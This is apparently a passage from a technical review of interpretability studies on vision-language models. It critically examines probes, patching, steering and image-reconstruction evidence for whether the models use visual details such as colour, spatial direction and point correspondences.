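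| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 471 / 22 | 0.892 / 0.915 | 53.04 / 53.20 |
| BLIP-2 | 461 / 32 | 0.812 / 0.797 | 27.50 / 25.23 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 460 / 33 | 0.653 / 0.650 | 32.02 / 26.75 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 437 / 56 | not reported | 26.60 / 32.93 |

The probes were about equally confident in both groups. For LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the distance was even larger in failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models represent the visual information well, and that the errors arise in how they resolve conflicts between the image and prior expectations.

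Some of the "failures" were probably correct answers. The researchers sorted items by the logits for the first token of the reply, but a model may begin with a word like "The" and name the colour later. For InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next-7B, the picture's colour ranked between 69th and 559th at that position, so it was rarely the next word. In a later experiment on 293 of the items, InternVL2-8B reported the picture's colour 83.6% of the time. If that rate holds for all 493 items, the model got only about 81 wrong, and at least 131 of its 212 "failures" were correct answers. The same calculation gives at least 80 of 137 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Sorting by the first token is more reliable for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and BLIP-2, where the colour word ranked second or third, but these two models have only 54 failures between them.

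It is also unclear whether the probes identified the colour. The paper describes them as classifying the visual attribute, but its limitations section says probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. The probes it used may have learned only to separate recoloured pictures from normal ones, in which case they could detect that something about the banana was odd without detecting that it was blue.

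The distances are harder still to interpret. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for colour and one for brightness, and the blue banana gives (1, 9) while the yellow one gives (0, 0). The distance between them is about 9.06, almost all of it from brightness. A model could also double all its hidden states, which would double every distance without adding any information, so comparing distances between models is meaningless. Comparisons within models gave inconsistent results, with distances 16% smaller in failures than in successes for LLaVA-v1.5-7B but 24% larger for the 13-billion-parameter version.

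Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also looked for measures that predict success. Across seven models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the average gap between the two final logits and 0.198 with distance. But they had defined success as a final gap above zero, and models with a larger average gap will nearly always have more items above zero. The correlation therefore explains little about why models favour "yellow".

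### Replacing the blue banana's hidden states

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also ran nine of the models on recoloured pictures and, at one layer, patched in hidden states from the original pictures. For 100 colour items per model, they counted how often the answer changed from the colour shown in the recoloured picture to the usual one.

| Positions replaced | Answers that changed, range over nine models |
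|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

The whole-sequence result was almost guaranteed. Each layer works only from the hidden states of the layer below, so once every position holds the yellow banana's states, the remaining layers repeat the computation for the yellow banana. The first token of the reply must then be the one the model gives for a yellow banana. This would happen at any layer, so the high rate isn't evidence that the answer is determined at the crossover. A yellow banana's states could hardly have supplied "blue", so the absence of answers that changed from the usual colour to the altered one is weak support for the researchers' conclusion that the influence runs in one direction.

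The image-token result is more informative, because the text positions kept their states from the blue banana and the answer still changed. In the three largest models, replacing the image tokens alone changed as many answers as replacing the whole sequence. So at this layer, the image positions still hold the colour that will determine the answer, and later layers read it from there, which meets the definition of use. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the image tokens alone changed 57 answers and replacing the whole sequence changed 82, which suggests that some of the colour information had already spread to the text positions.

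These changes all occurred on pictures where the model had answered with the altered colour, so they are evidence that it uses colour information when it answers correctly. A run that already ends in "yellow" can't show the same effect when it receives a yellow banana's states. But if a model answers "yellow" for both pictures, we can tell without an intervention that the difference between them did not determine its answer. It is still an open question whether blue was decodable in these failures, and the answer depends on the probes.

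### Why the last token had no effect

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching, a standard method for text models, fails on vision-language models because visual information is spread over many tokens. Timing seems a better explanation. Consider a model that reports both bananas correctly, and patch states from the yellow banana's run into the blue banana's run:

| Positions patched | At an early layer | At the last layer |
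|---|---|---|
| Image positions | "yellow" | "blue" |
| Answer position | "blue" | "yellow" |

Overwriting the answer position at an early layer has no effect, because it does not yet contain the colour and later layers will still read "blue" from the unchanged image positions. At the last layer, the first token of the reply depends only on the answer position, so a patch there must produce the other picture's answer. Between these layers, the effect of patching must shift from the image positions to the answer position, as it did in the counting experiments of Che and colleagues.

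The paper's worked examples patch layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2-8B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B, each one or two layers before that model's average crossover. At these layers the logit lens, which reads the same last token, doesn't usually show "blue" ahead either. A null result there means only that the answer position did not yet control the colour, not that the model never uses colour information at that position.

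*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* confirms this with the same dataset and five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. It patched only the answer position, but at every layer. When it changed the picture but not the question, most of the effect built up within a window of 7 to 16 layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through the network.

Steering at the last token can work too. Golovanevsky and colleagues took the average difference between hidden states for "this strawberry" and "most strawberries" questions about the same picture. Adding this difference at the last token over several layers shifted an average of 92.5% of colour answers from the usual colour to the pictured one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues included the same three models among the ten they tested, but found that their own steering direction had no effect at the last token.

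*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) reports another null result from patching one position at a time. Zhang asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of the models' errors, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at some middle layer. At any single layer and position, patching from other pictures corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer does not influence the final one.

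The design made this result almost inevitable. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the model says "no". Zhang required the donor picture to have a different correct answer, so the donor's answer was also "no". Copying a state between two runs that both end in "no" should leave the answer unchanged, even if that state completely determines the answer.

The logit-lens figures are also ambiguous, because middle layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce the same pattern. Among the errors, these layers ranked "yes" first in 95–100% of cases where it was the correct answer, but ranked "no" first in under 5% of cases where "no" was correct.

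### Which heads bring in the usual colour

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* also looked for the components that let a model give an object's usual colour. It showed models a recoloured object and asked about both its colour in the picture and its usual colour. For each model, the researchers kept only the items where it answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of 467. Patching identified a small set of attention heads, and the researchers then zeroed the output of those that promoted the patched-in answer. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those about the pictured colour. They conclude that the models follow the picture by default and need these heads to bring in the prior.

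That conclusion partly reflects how the heads were chosen. When heads were selected by changing the picture instead of the question, removing them changed between 1.8% (PaliGemma 10B) and 40.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) of the answers about the pictured colour. The results still support an asymmetry, but a smaller one. The study didn't test whether removing these heads would correct a model that calls a blue banana yellow.

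### Small gains from steering

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes in three models. One method added the average difference between hidden states for recoloured and normal pictures, this time at every token position. The other used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen features associated with the recoloured pictures and weaken those associated with normal ones. The table shows the best result for each method on 293 items.

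| Model | Wrong before steering | Added direction: corrected / newly wrong | Autoencoder: corrected / newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 48 | 16 / 6 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34 | 11 / 1 | 8 / 2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 41 | 6 / 2 | 6 / 0 |

The largest net gain was 3.8 percentage points, for InternVL2-8B with the autoencoder. The researchers tried five layers and several strengths, apparently on these same items, so part of the gain may be luck. In that model, steering worked best at layer 3 and gained 0.3 points or less at the crossover.

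The direction is an average over objects with many different new colours, so it can't carry the information that a particular banana is blue. It may instead make the model rely more on the picture in general. The results are consistent with the model having usable colour information in some of the cases it got wrong, but most errors remained.

### Redrawing the picture from the model's hidden states

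Reconstructing the picture from a hidden state is a stricter test of whether the state contains a particular attribute. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing or Knowing?*, a study of models that answer from prior knowledge instead of from the image. They trained an image decoder to redraw pictures from the hidden states at the image positions in a model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it was unlikely to draw a horse with a fifth leg unless the hidden states encoded one.

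The altered animals came from the benchmark in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026). Human annotators found the altered leg count in 93.4% of the pictures redrawn from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and in 97.8% of those from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. The models scored close to zero on these animals. In a separate test with 50 recoloured objects per model, annotators found the altered colour in 94–98% of the redrawn pictures.

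Because the models have preserved the visual evidence, Li and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in using it. Their test avoids the ambiguity of a distance, since a redrawn picture has a specific colour and number of legs. The model can't use the information at the image positions in the last layer, because no later layer reads them. But those states are computed from earlier ones, so the image positions must have carried the same details through the whole network.

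The annotators did the counting, though, so as with the stones on the Go board, this result doesn't show that the model had worked out the number. Colour questions don't require counting, but the six models that Li and colleagues tested behaviourally tended to follow the picture on them, so there is no matching behavioural failure to compare with the colour result.

In the behavioural test, they asked each question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. Their benchmark has 3,049 items about colour, number, size, weight and surroundings. A model scores on an item only if it prefers the right answer both times, so a model that always followed the image would score zero, even if it recognised everything in the image correctly. The six models, which had up to 9 billion parameters, averaged 14.7%. Some errors came from following the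 image instead of prior knowledge. For example, a model shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image still answered "red".

Replacing the picture with a sentence such as "The horse has 5 legs" raised the average to 43.4%. When told to, the models ignored the sentence about as often as they ignored the picture (69.5% against 68.9%), but they followed the sentence far more often (73.9% against 45.7%). Part of that difference may arise because pictures are harder to interpret than a sentence that states the answer, which is why Li and colleagues treat the sentence condition as an upper bound.

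Steering along one learned direction at the last token, without either instruction, raised the average on pictures from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered it to 5.9%. Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples about surroundings and similar properties raised it to 52.7%, with large gains on colour and much smaller ones on number and weight. In the fine-tuned models, patching attention outputs at the last token in a limited band of middle to upper layers also shifted the answer between picture and prior.

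Other researchers have tried to separate perception from the prior using only the model's outputs. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) sampled eight written chains of reasoning for each question about an unusual picture. The chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight samples than with one, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models had access to the visual evidence. But more attempts would also help a model that was guessing. Choosing at random between two answers gives a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight tries.

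*See, Think, Use* (2026) asks the model to draw a box around each thing it has to count. For one edited picture of a pig, the boxes matched the edit but the model's answer did not. This is better evidence than repeated sampling, because each box has to mark a place in the picture. But the boxes come from a separate request, which may lead the model to examine details that it doesn't process when asked only for a number.

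## Spatial directions: a decodable answer that may not come from the image

The recoloured banana is not the colour a model would predict without seeing the picture. In ordinary photographs, the picture and the prediction usually agree. A window is almost always above a sink, so a model could answer "above" without using the picture, and a probe that decodes "above" might be picking up that prediction.

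Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* how easily such a result can be mistaken for unused visual knowledge. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they trained probes, found an intervention that seemed to let the model use this knowledge, and only then replaced the images.

### What the probes and the intervention suggested

The questions come from *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), where a program used 3D scans of rooms to compute where one object lies relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. Liao and colleagues kept the 1,047 questions whose answer lies on a single axis. They gave each question two options, such as "above" and "below", in random order, so chance accuracy is 50%. They also trained linear probes to predict the correct direction from the hidden state at the answer position.

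| Axis | Questions | Model's answers (%) | Best probe (%) | Probe with shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 518 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 57 |
| Above/below | 376 | 58.5 | 94.1 | 63 |
| Front/back | 153 | 30.7 | 77.2 | 55 |

The probe did best on above/below, where the model's answers were not much better than chance. On front/back, the model chose the wrong direction more than two-thirds of the time, although a probe predicted the right one with 77% accuracy.

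Liao and colleagues then tried to make the model use the above/below information. In five of its later layers, they took the 64 neurons that best separated the two directions and added this vector to the output:

γ · s(x) · d

Here d is the direction in the hidden state that separates "above" questions from "below" questions, s(x) is the combined activity of the 64 neurons on question x, and γ sets the strength of the edit. Unlike the steering in the counting experiments, this edit doesn't require the question's correct answer. With γ = 2, accuracy on above/below questions rose from 59% to 79%, while left/right accuracy barely changed (82% to 81%). The same edit in layers 2–6 had no effect. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers tried different values of γ on the evaluation questions, so 79% may be slightly too high.

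The natural conclusion would be that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had accurate visual information about above and below and began to use it once the signal was strong enough.

### The same tests without the image

Liao and colleagues next repeated the questions with five replacements for each image: a grey rectangle, a black rectangle, random noise, the original cut into shuffled patches, and a real photograph from another question about the same axis. The wrong photograph is an important control because a blank image might disrupt the model by being unlike its training images. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, which averages the accuracy on questions with each of the two correct answers, so it doesn't depend on which answer is more common.

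| Axis | Original | Grey | Black | Noise | Shuffled patches | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.1 | 50.7 |
| Above/below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| Front/back | 31.6 | 46.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 45.7 |

The results fall into three classes. Left/right is "grounded", because the model needs the image to answer correctly. Above/below is a "prior", because the model does about as well with a grey rectangle or the wrong photograph. Front/back is "inverted", because the model does worse than chance with the image and roughly at chance without it. Raw accuracy on front/back rose from 31% to 45% when the image was grey, so something in the original pictures must have been leading the model to the wrong answer.

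Shuffling the image patches was a partial exception, because it lowered above/below accuracy by 9 points, which shouldn't happen if the model ignores the picture completely. But substituting the wrong photograph had almost no effect, so the model was using little or nothing of the right photograph's content.

The intervention raised accuracy on above/below by 21 points with the picture and by 19 points with a grey image in its place, so the improvement is no evidence that the model had started to use visual information. Basu and colleagues had found that a near-perfect probe need not lead to an effective correction. Here the correction worked, but it didn't show that the probe had found something visual.

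Steering can also fail without the image. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) asked models which quarter of a picture contained an object, and added a direction at the object's name to push the answer towards another quarter. With the original images, this direction changed more answers to the target quarter than a random direction did, by 15.6 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16.8 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With a blank image, the effect was indistinguishable from noise. Wang and Xu conclude that the direction is grounded in the image. However, the models may instead give the same answer to every blank image so confidently that the push can't change it. This possibility makes the loss of an effect on blank images harder to interpret than its survival would be.

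### Where the above/below information comes from

Liao and colleagues explain the above/below result as a default. They say that the model tends to answer "above", and that the probe's 94% reflects this tendency. The correct answer is "above" for 31% of the questions and "below" for 69%. From the raw and balanced accuracies, they calculate that the model gets about 99% of the "above" questions right and 40% of the "below" ones:

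raw accuracy = 0.31 × 99 + 0.69 × 40 ≈ 58%

balanced accuracy = (99 + 40) / 2 ≈ 70%

The same calculation applies to the grey image and the intervention, but the last two rows of this table are approximate because of rounding. All figures are percentages.

| Condition | "Above" questions right | "Below" questions right | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "above" | 100 | 0 | 31 | 50 |
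| Always answering "below" | 0 | 100 | 69 | 50 |
| Original image | 99 | 40 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| Grey image | 98 | 42 | 59.6 | 70.3 |
| Original image, with intervention | 96 | 71 | 79 | 84 |
| Grey image, with intervention | 92 | 73 | 79 | 82 |

The model leans towards "above", but a constant preference can't explain these numbers. With a grey image, it answered "below" to about 30% of the questions and was almost always right when it did, so it must have been getting information from the wording of individual questions. The intervention also made it answer "below" more often, whereas a stronger preference for "above" would have lowered raw accuracy towards 31%.

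A constant preference can't explain the probe either. If the hidden states differed only in ways unrelated to the correct answer, a probe could do no better than predict "below" every time and score 69%. Reaching 94% requires information that varies from question to question, which can come only from the wording or the image.

The decoded answer could plausibly come from the wording of the question. In *ViewSpatial Bench*, the published dataset, one question asks where a table is relative to a television, and the answer is "down". Three others ask about a window and a sink in different photographs of the same room, and the answer is "above" each time. Unless Liao and colleagues put all the photographs of a room in either the training set or the test set, the probe could have learned the answers for some pairs of objects in training and then been tested on the same pairs.

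The simplest way to find out whether the probe's accuracy depends on the image would be to run the probe on hidden states from grey images. Liao and colleagues replaced the image and found that the model's answers hardly depend on it. They also report how the replacement affects the gain from the intervention, but not how it affects the probe. If the probe still scored about 94% on grey images, the wording would be enough to explain its success. If its accuracy fell substantially, the hidden state would contain visual information about above and below that the model's answers don't use, which is the interpretation the paper rejects.

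Two other results don't settle whether the decoded direction comes from the image. Probes on the average of the image positions scored only 59–67% across the three axes, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that the language model works out the direction later. But averaged probes also did badly on the truck's blinkers and on relative position, even for models that answered well. Qwen3-VL-8B answered above/below questions with 94.6% balanced accuracy, and the paper classes those answers as a prior too. If that score stays about the same without images, a model can get nearly every answer from the wording, and a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B may not need visual information to reach 94%.

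*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of check on hallucination detectors, which use a model's internal signals to predict whether something it mentions is absent from the picture. The study kept the original captions and labels but replaced the pictures with blanks. Most detectors got much worse, but PAS and SVAR still performed well on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B, so they could work without the picture on these models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, however, SVAR got worse. Results on one model therefore don't establish whether a readout depends on the image in another.

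Overall accuracy on a benchmark can depend strongly on the image even if the model answers one type of question from the wording, so testing the benchmark as a whole could easily miss the problem. *GeoLatent* (2026) tested a model built for 3D reasoning on 4,607 single-image ViewSpatial questions. The model's accuracy fell from 43.2% to 27.1% with blank images, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

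### Fourteen models and other benchmarks

Liao and colleagues repeated the behavioural tests and probes on 13 more models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. This table gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of eight of the 14 models with the original images.

| Model | Left/right | Above/below | Front/back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7 | 94.6 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
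| InternVL3-8B | 86.0 | 89.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6 | 69.8 | 31.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8 | 74.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8 | 78.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.7 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4 | 57.4 | 47.8 |

The paper's abstract overstates the front/back result when it says that the three classes hold across all fourteen models. With 153 questions, random guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%, and only six models were clearly below that range. Three models were also at chance on left/right.

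Qwen2.5-VL-7B does much better on depth in other benchmarks. In What'sUp, which shows objects arranged on a table, it distinguished "in front" from "behind" with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 48.5% when given the wrong photograph. In 3DSRBench, a set of questions about real scenes, it identified the object closer to the camera with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 49.4% when given the wrong photograph. It also used the image to tell "on" from "under" in What'sUp (99.5% against 47.6%), but not to compare heights in 3DSRBench, where it scored about 56% with or without the picture. The classes therefore describe how a model handles a particular kind of question, not its general ability to perceive height or depth.

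### Depth with the wrong sign

Liao and colleagues conclude that the models detect a real depth cue in ViewSpatial but interpret it with the wrong sign. They suggest that the models learned a different convention for "front" and "back" than the benchmark's, and leave the origin of the conflict to future work. The benchmark's labels suggest a simple version of this explanation, in which the models judge depth correctly but use the two words differently.

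ViewSpatial may use "front" for whatever lies further ahead of the camera, whereas people usually say a chair is "in front of" the blinds when the chair is nearer to the viewer. In one of the benchmark's examples, a person stands at a bookshelf facing a window, and the window's direction counts as "front". The labels for camera questions seem to follow the same rule. One of them places a chair "back-down" from some blinds, although a chair is usually nearer to the camera than the window behind it. Near the start of the dataset, 13 answers combine a vertical direction with a depth direction, and 12 of these pair "front" with "up" or "back" with "down".

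In most photographs, objects further away appear higher in the picture. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found this pattern in 80.9% of the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, and the opposite in about 10%. If "front" meant nearer to the camera, it should usually go with "down". The same study found that models often confuse height in the picture with distance. That confusion would help on most photographs, so it doesn't readily explain scores far below chance.

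A difference in wording would also explain why the inversion is worse in better models. The four models that score highest on left/right have the four lowest scores on front/back, as we would expect if they perceive depth well and the benchmark marks their correct answers as wrong.

Liao and colleagues tried to rule out a wording problem by replacing "front/back" with "closer/farther" from the camera. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 28.1% with the first wording and 32.7% with the second. But if they translated "front" as "closer" while the labels use it to mean "farther", the new questions kept the same mismatch with the labels. Checking the 153 labels against the objects' measured distances would show whether this happened.

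In seven of eight models, steering the hidden state in the direction the probe associated with the correct label made the model less likely to give that label. This would happen if the model misread depth, or if the probe had learned the benchmark's meaning of "front" while the model used the ordinary one.

In the most striking correction, Liao and colleagues rotated part of the hidden state by about 180 degrees, which raised front/back accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B from 21.4% to 77.1%. Reversing every answer the model gave would have raised it to 78.6%. The rotation therefore shows that a simple change inside the model can reverse its answers, but it doesn't reveal any depth information that the original answers lacked. It requires no training, but someone needs labelled examples to know that the answers should be reversed.

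Rotation worked less well on other models. The best version of it gained 15.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4 on Pixtral-12B, while a small trained edit gained 42.9 and 32.5. The researchers take these differences as evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B encodes depth in a simple code and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in a more distributed one.

The direction the probe reads may not be the one that determines the answer. On Qwen3-VL-8B, reversing the hidden state along the probe's direction left front/back accuracy at 21.4%, whereas reversing four other components raised it to 81.0%. Similarly, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, erasing the probe's direction lowered above/below accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.7%, but erasing the difference between the average "above" and "below" states lowered it to 50.0%.

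### Mirage Probes

Models sometimes answer confidently about an image they never received, a behaviour researchers call a mirage. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, asked whether a model's hidden states show signs of similar behaviour when the image is present. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage if the model said it couldn't answer without the image.

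Each question was rephrased four times to find pairs of replies about the same image with different labels, which make it harder for probes to rely on the topic. Linear probes trained on these pairs reached 72.2% accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 64.9% and 52.2% for a classifier that used only the words of the replies. The hidden states therefore seem to add a little information beyond the words.

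A probe trained on the difference between hidden states with and without the image did far better, reaching 97.4% for Ovis2.5-2B and 96.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B on radiology questions. But the labels depend on how the model behaves without the image, and this probe's input is computed partly from hidden states in that same condition.

The labels are also an imperfect measure of whether the model used the image. A model might guess "no fracture" without an X-ray, then give the same answer after using the X-ray to confirm it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the study had no wrong-image condition, which could have separated this case from one where the model repeats its guess regardless of the image. A model that kept saying "no fracture" when given an X-ray of a broken bone would not be using the image properly.

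Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. The model may answer from the wording, or it may form a false internal image and answer from that. To measure the first, they calculate how much the question raises the log probability of the correct answer a* compared with a prompt that only asks "What is the answer?":

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | empty prompt)

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, but −0.41 on the radiology questions. The wording of the radiology questions didn't help, yet the model often gave the same answer without the image. The researchers suggest that it was relying on a false internal image, a hypothesis they say needs testing with interventions. A tendency to report normal findings could produce the same pattern.

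### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

Removing the whole image can't show which part of it a model uses. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region relevant to each question and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed:

VSI = KL(output with the original image ‖ output with the blurred image)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Across six models and three benchmarks, VSI was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions.

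Zhang then took 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had a VSI below 0.05 and trained probes on the vision encoder of each model. The probes distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' most likely token changed on only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first to get a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 and concludes that the language models fail to pass on what their encoders detect.

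The subtraction exaggerates the gap, because a probe would score 50% by guessing, while a model that never changed its answer would score zero. The questions were also chosen because blurring hardly affected Qwen3-VL-8B, so its low rate of changed answers is expected. The other five models are a better test, though Zhang found that different models tend to be insensitive on the same questions.

More importantly, the probe detects blur, and none of the questions ask about blur. A blurred dog may still be recognisable, or the rest of the picture may make it obvious that a dog is there, and in either case the model should give the same answer. On POPE, a benchmark about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of questions where blurring affected it least. Blurring the whole image also had a much larger effect than blurring just the relevant region. In a sample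 of 200 questions, VSI was below 0.05 for 6% when the whole image was blurred, compared with 41.5% when only the region was.

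## Matching points across two images: two places where the answer is lost

A model has to compare two pictures to tell which of four points in one matches a marked point in the other. Neither picture alone contains the answer, and the model can't guess it from the wording of the question, the way it can guess that a window is above a sink without looking. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) used such questions to find out how far the result of a comparison travels inside six open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

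### The task and four ways to score it

Each question shows two images. The first has a location marked "REF", and the second has four locations marked A to D, one of which corresponds to it. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. The questions come in three main kinds:

- In the synthetic questions, both images contain the same four shapes in different positions. The shapes are either random closed curves, called squiggles, or familiar outlines that have names. Every option has an exact copy in the first image, so the model has to find the one that matches REF in particular.
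- In the HPatches questions, the matching points are the same spot on a surface that has changed its appearance between two views.
- In the SPair-71k questions, the matching points are the same part of two different objects, such as the pedals of two bicycles.

The models' vision encoders process each image separately. Zhang confirmed this for Qwen3-VL-8B by altering the first image and checking that the encoder's output for the second stayed the same. Inside the language model, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the hidden states of the first image can't depend on the second. The model must therefore compare the images when positions in the second image attend to the first, or later, when the text positions draw on both.

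Zhang measured each model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy after calibration, which corrects for a preference for certain letters. Zhang also scored each model with two probes. The input-matched probe uses the hidden state at the answer position. The privileged probe receives the coordinates of all five marked points and compares the hidden states at those image positions. The results for squiggles are below, in per cent, and the calibrated figures are approximate.

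| Measure | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 31 | 41 |
| Calibrated answers | 30 | 43 |
| Input-matched probe | 36 | 64 |
| Privileged probe | 100 | 100 |

The privileged probe, like Fu and colleagues' readouts, is given the coordinates of the points, whereas Qwen3-VL-8B must find them itself. The probe's score therefore doesn't show that the model has every answer and fails to report more than half of them. The matching shapes are identical pixel for pixel, so a program that subtracted one patch of pixels from another would also score 100% if it were given the right patches. The probe is nearly perfect even on the vision encoder's output, before any comparison between the images has taken place.

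With the input-matched probe, the gap for Qwen3-VL-8B shrinks from 59 points to 23, or 21 after calibration. The probe was still trained on the task, but Zhang gives good reason to doubt that training alone produced the gap. The same kind of probe, trained in the same way, beat the calibrated answers by at most 2.6 points on HPatches and SPair-71k, where training alone should have produced a similar gap.

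### Do the shapes need names?

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, had offered a different explanation for failures on squiggles. They argue that vision-language models turn images into words and then compare the words, which works for a star but not for a shape without a name. In their test, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0% of squiggles correctly, while a privileged probe scored 74.2%.

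The reported gap is the probe's score minus the better of the model's scores with and without written reasoning. This choice matters because names help most when the model can write them down. The table separates the two comparisons and gives all figures in percentage points, with named items first and unnamed items second.

| Model and material | Probe minus direct answers | Probe minus better score |
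|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, shapes | 45.9 / 45.2 | 2.7 / 45.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, shapes | 0.3 / 29.0 | 0.1 / 29.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SPair-71k | 14.8 / 21.3 | 3.3 / 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, SPair-71k | 22.4 / 22.9 | 10.0 / 16.7 |

When Qwen3-VL-2B answers directly, its gap is as large for stars and circles as for squiggles. Names make a large difference for Qwen3-VL-8B on shapes, but almost none for InternVL3.5-8B on photographs. Written reasoning can also reduce accuracy when the objects have no names. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, as the model compared descriptions that were often invented.

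Zhang repeated the comparison with an input-matched probe. The gap between the probe's score and the model's accuracy was only 1.8 points larger for squiggles than for named shapes in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 2.8 points larger in Qwen3-VL-2B. Names raised both by similar amounts. After calibration, the gaps for Qwen3-VL-8B were 21.3 points for squiggles and 19.0 for named shapes. For Qwen3-VL-2B they were 6.0 and −0.2, so names may still affect the gap somewhat in the smaller model.

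This is good evidence that a gap can arise without any lack of names, but it doesn't rule out Shahgir and colleagues' explanation for their own results. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 99.7% of their questions about named shapes, compared with 63% of Zhang's. The two studies ask for the answer in different formats, and Zhang warns against comparing their accuracies directly. There is almost no gap on named shapes in Shahgir and colleagues' format, but a large one in Zhang's. In Zhang's version, the model could always find the letter of a shape it was given by name, and Zhang calculates from its success at naming the REF shape that it should have got about 82% right, so something other than a lack of names must be lowering its accuracy.

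Shahgir and colleagues also tested their explanation by teaching models names for ten squiggles. The lessons used single images, so the models didn't practise matching shapes between images. The table shows the models' accuracy on the matching task afterwards, in per cent.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8 | 65.1 |
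| People's names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary nouns, such as "anchor" | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Names clearly can help, although the lessons also made the squiggles easier for the privileged probe to match, so some of the improvement may come from better visual features. Models can also learn to match shapes without names. After training on 1,000 pairs of images with squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 98.7% of new squiggles and 90.5% of moderately complex mazes, a kind of shape it had not seen in training. Shahgir and colleagues accept that names are only one way to close the gap, but they disagree with Zhang about why it exists.

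### Exact copies: the answer arrives but has little effect

For squiggles, the input-matched probe finds information at the answer position that the model's answers don't reflect. Zhang tested whether the model uses it by editing the hidden state h there, in the layer where the probe worked best. The edits either removed what the probe reads or amplified it:

remove: h′ = h − P(h − μ)

amplify: h′ = h + (γ − 1) · P(h − μ)

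Here μ is the average hidden state, P keeps only the part along the probe's directions, and γ is 2 or 4. The probe has three directions because choosing among four options requires only the differences between them. Neither edit used the correct answer. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, no more than when editing random directions. Zhang concludes that the decoded answer is not on the path to the output.

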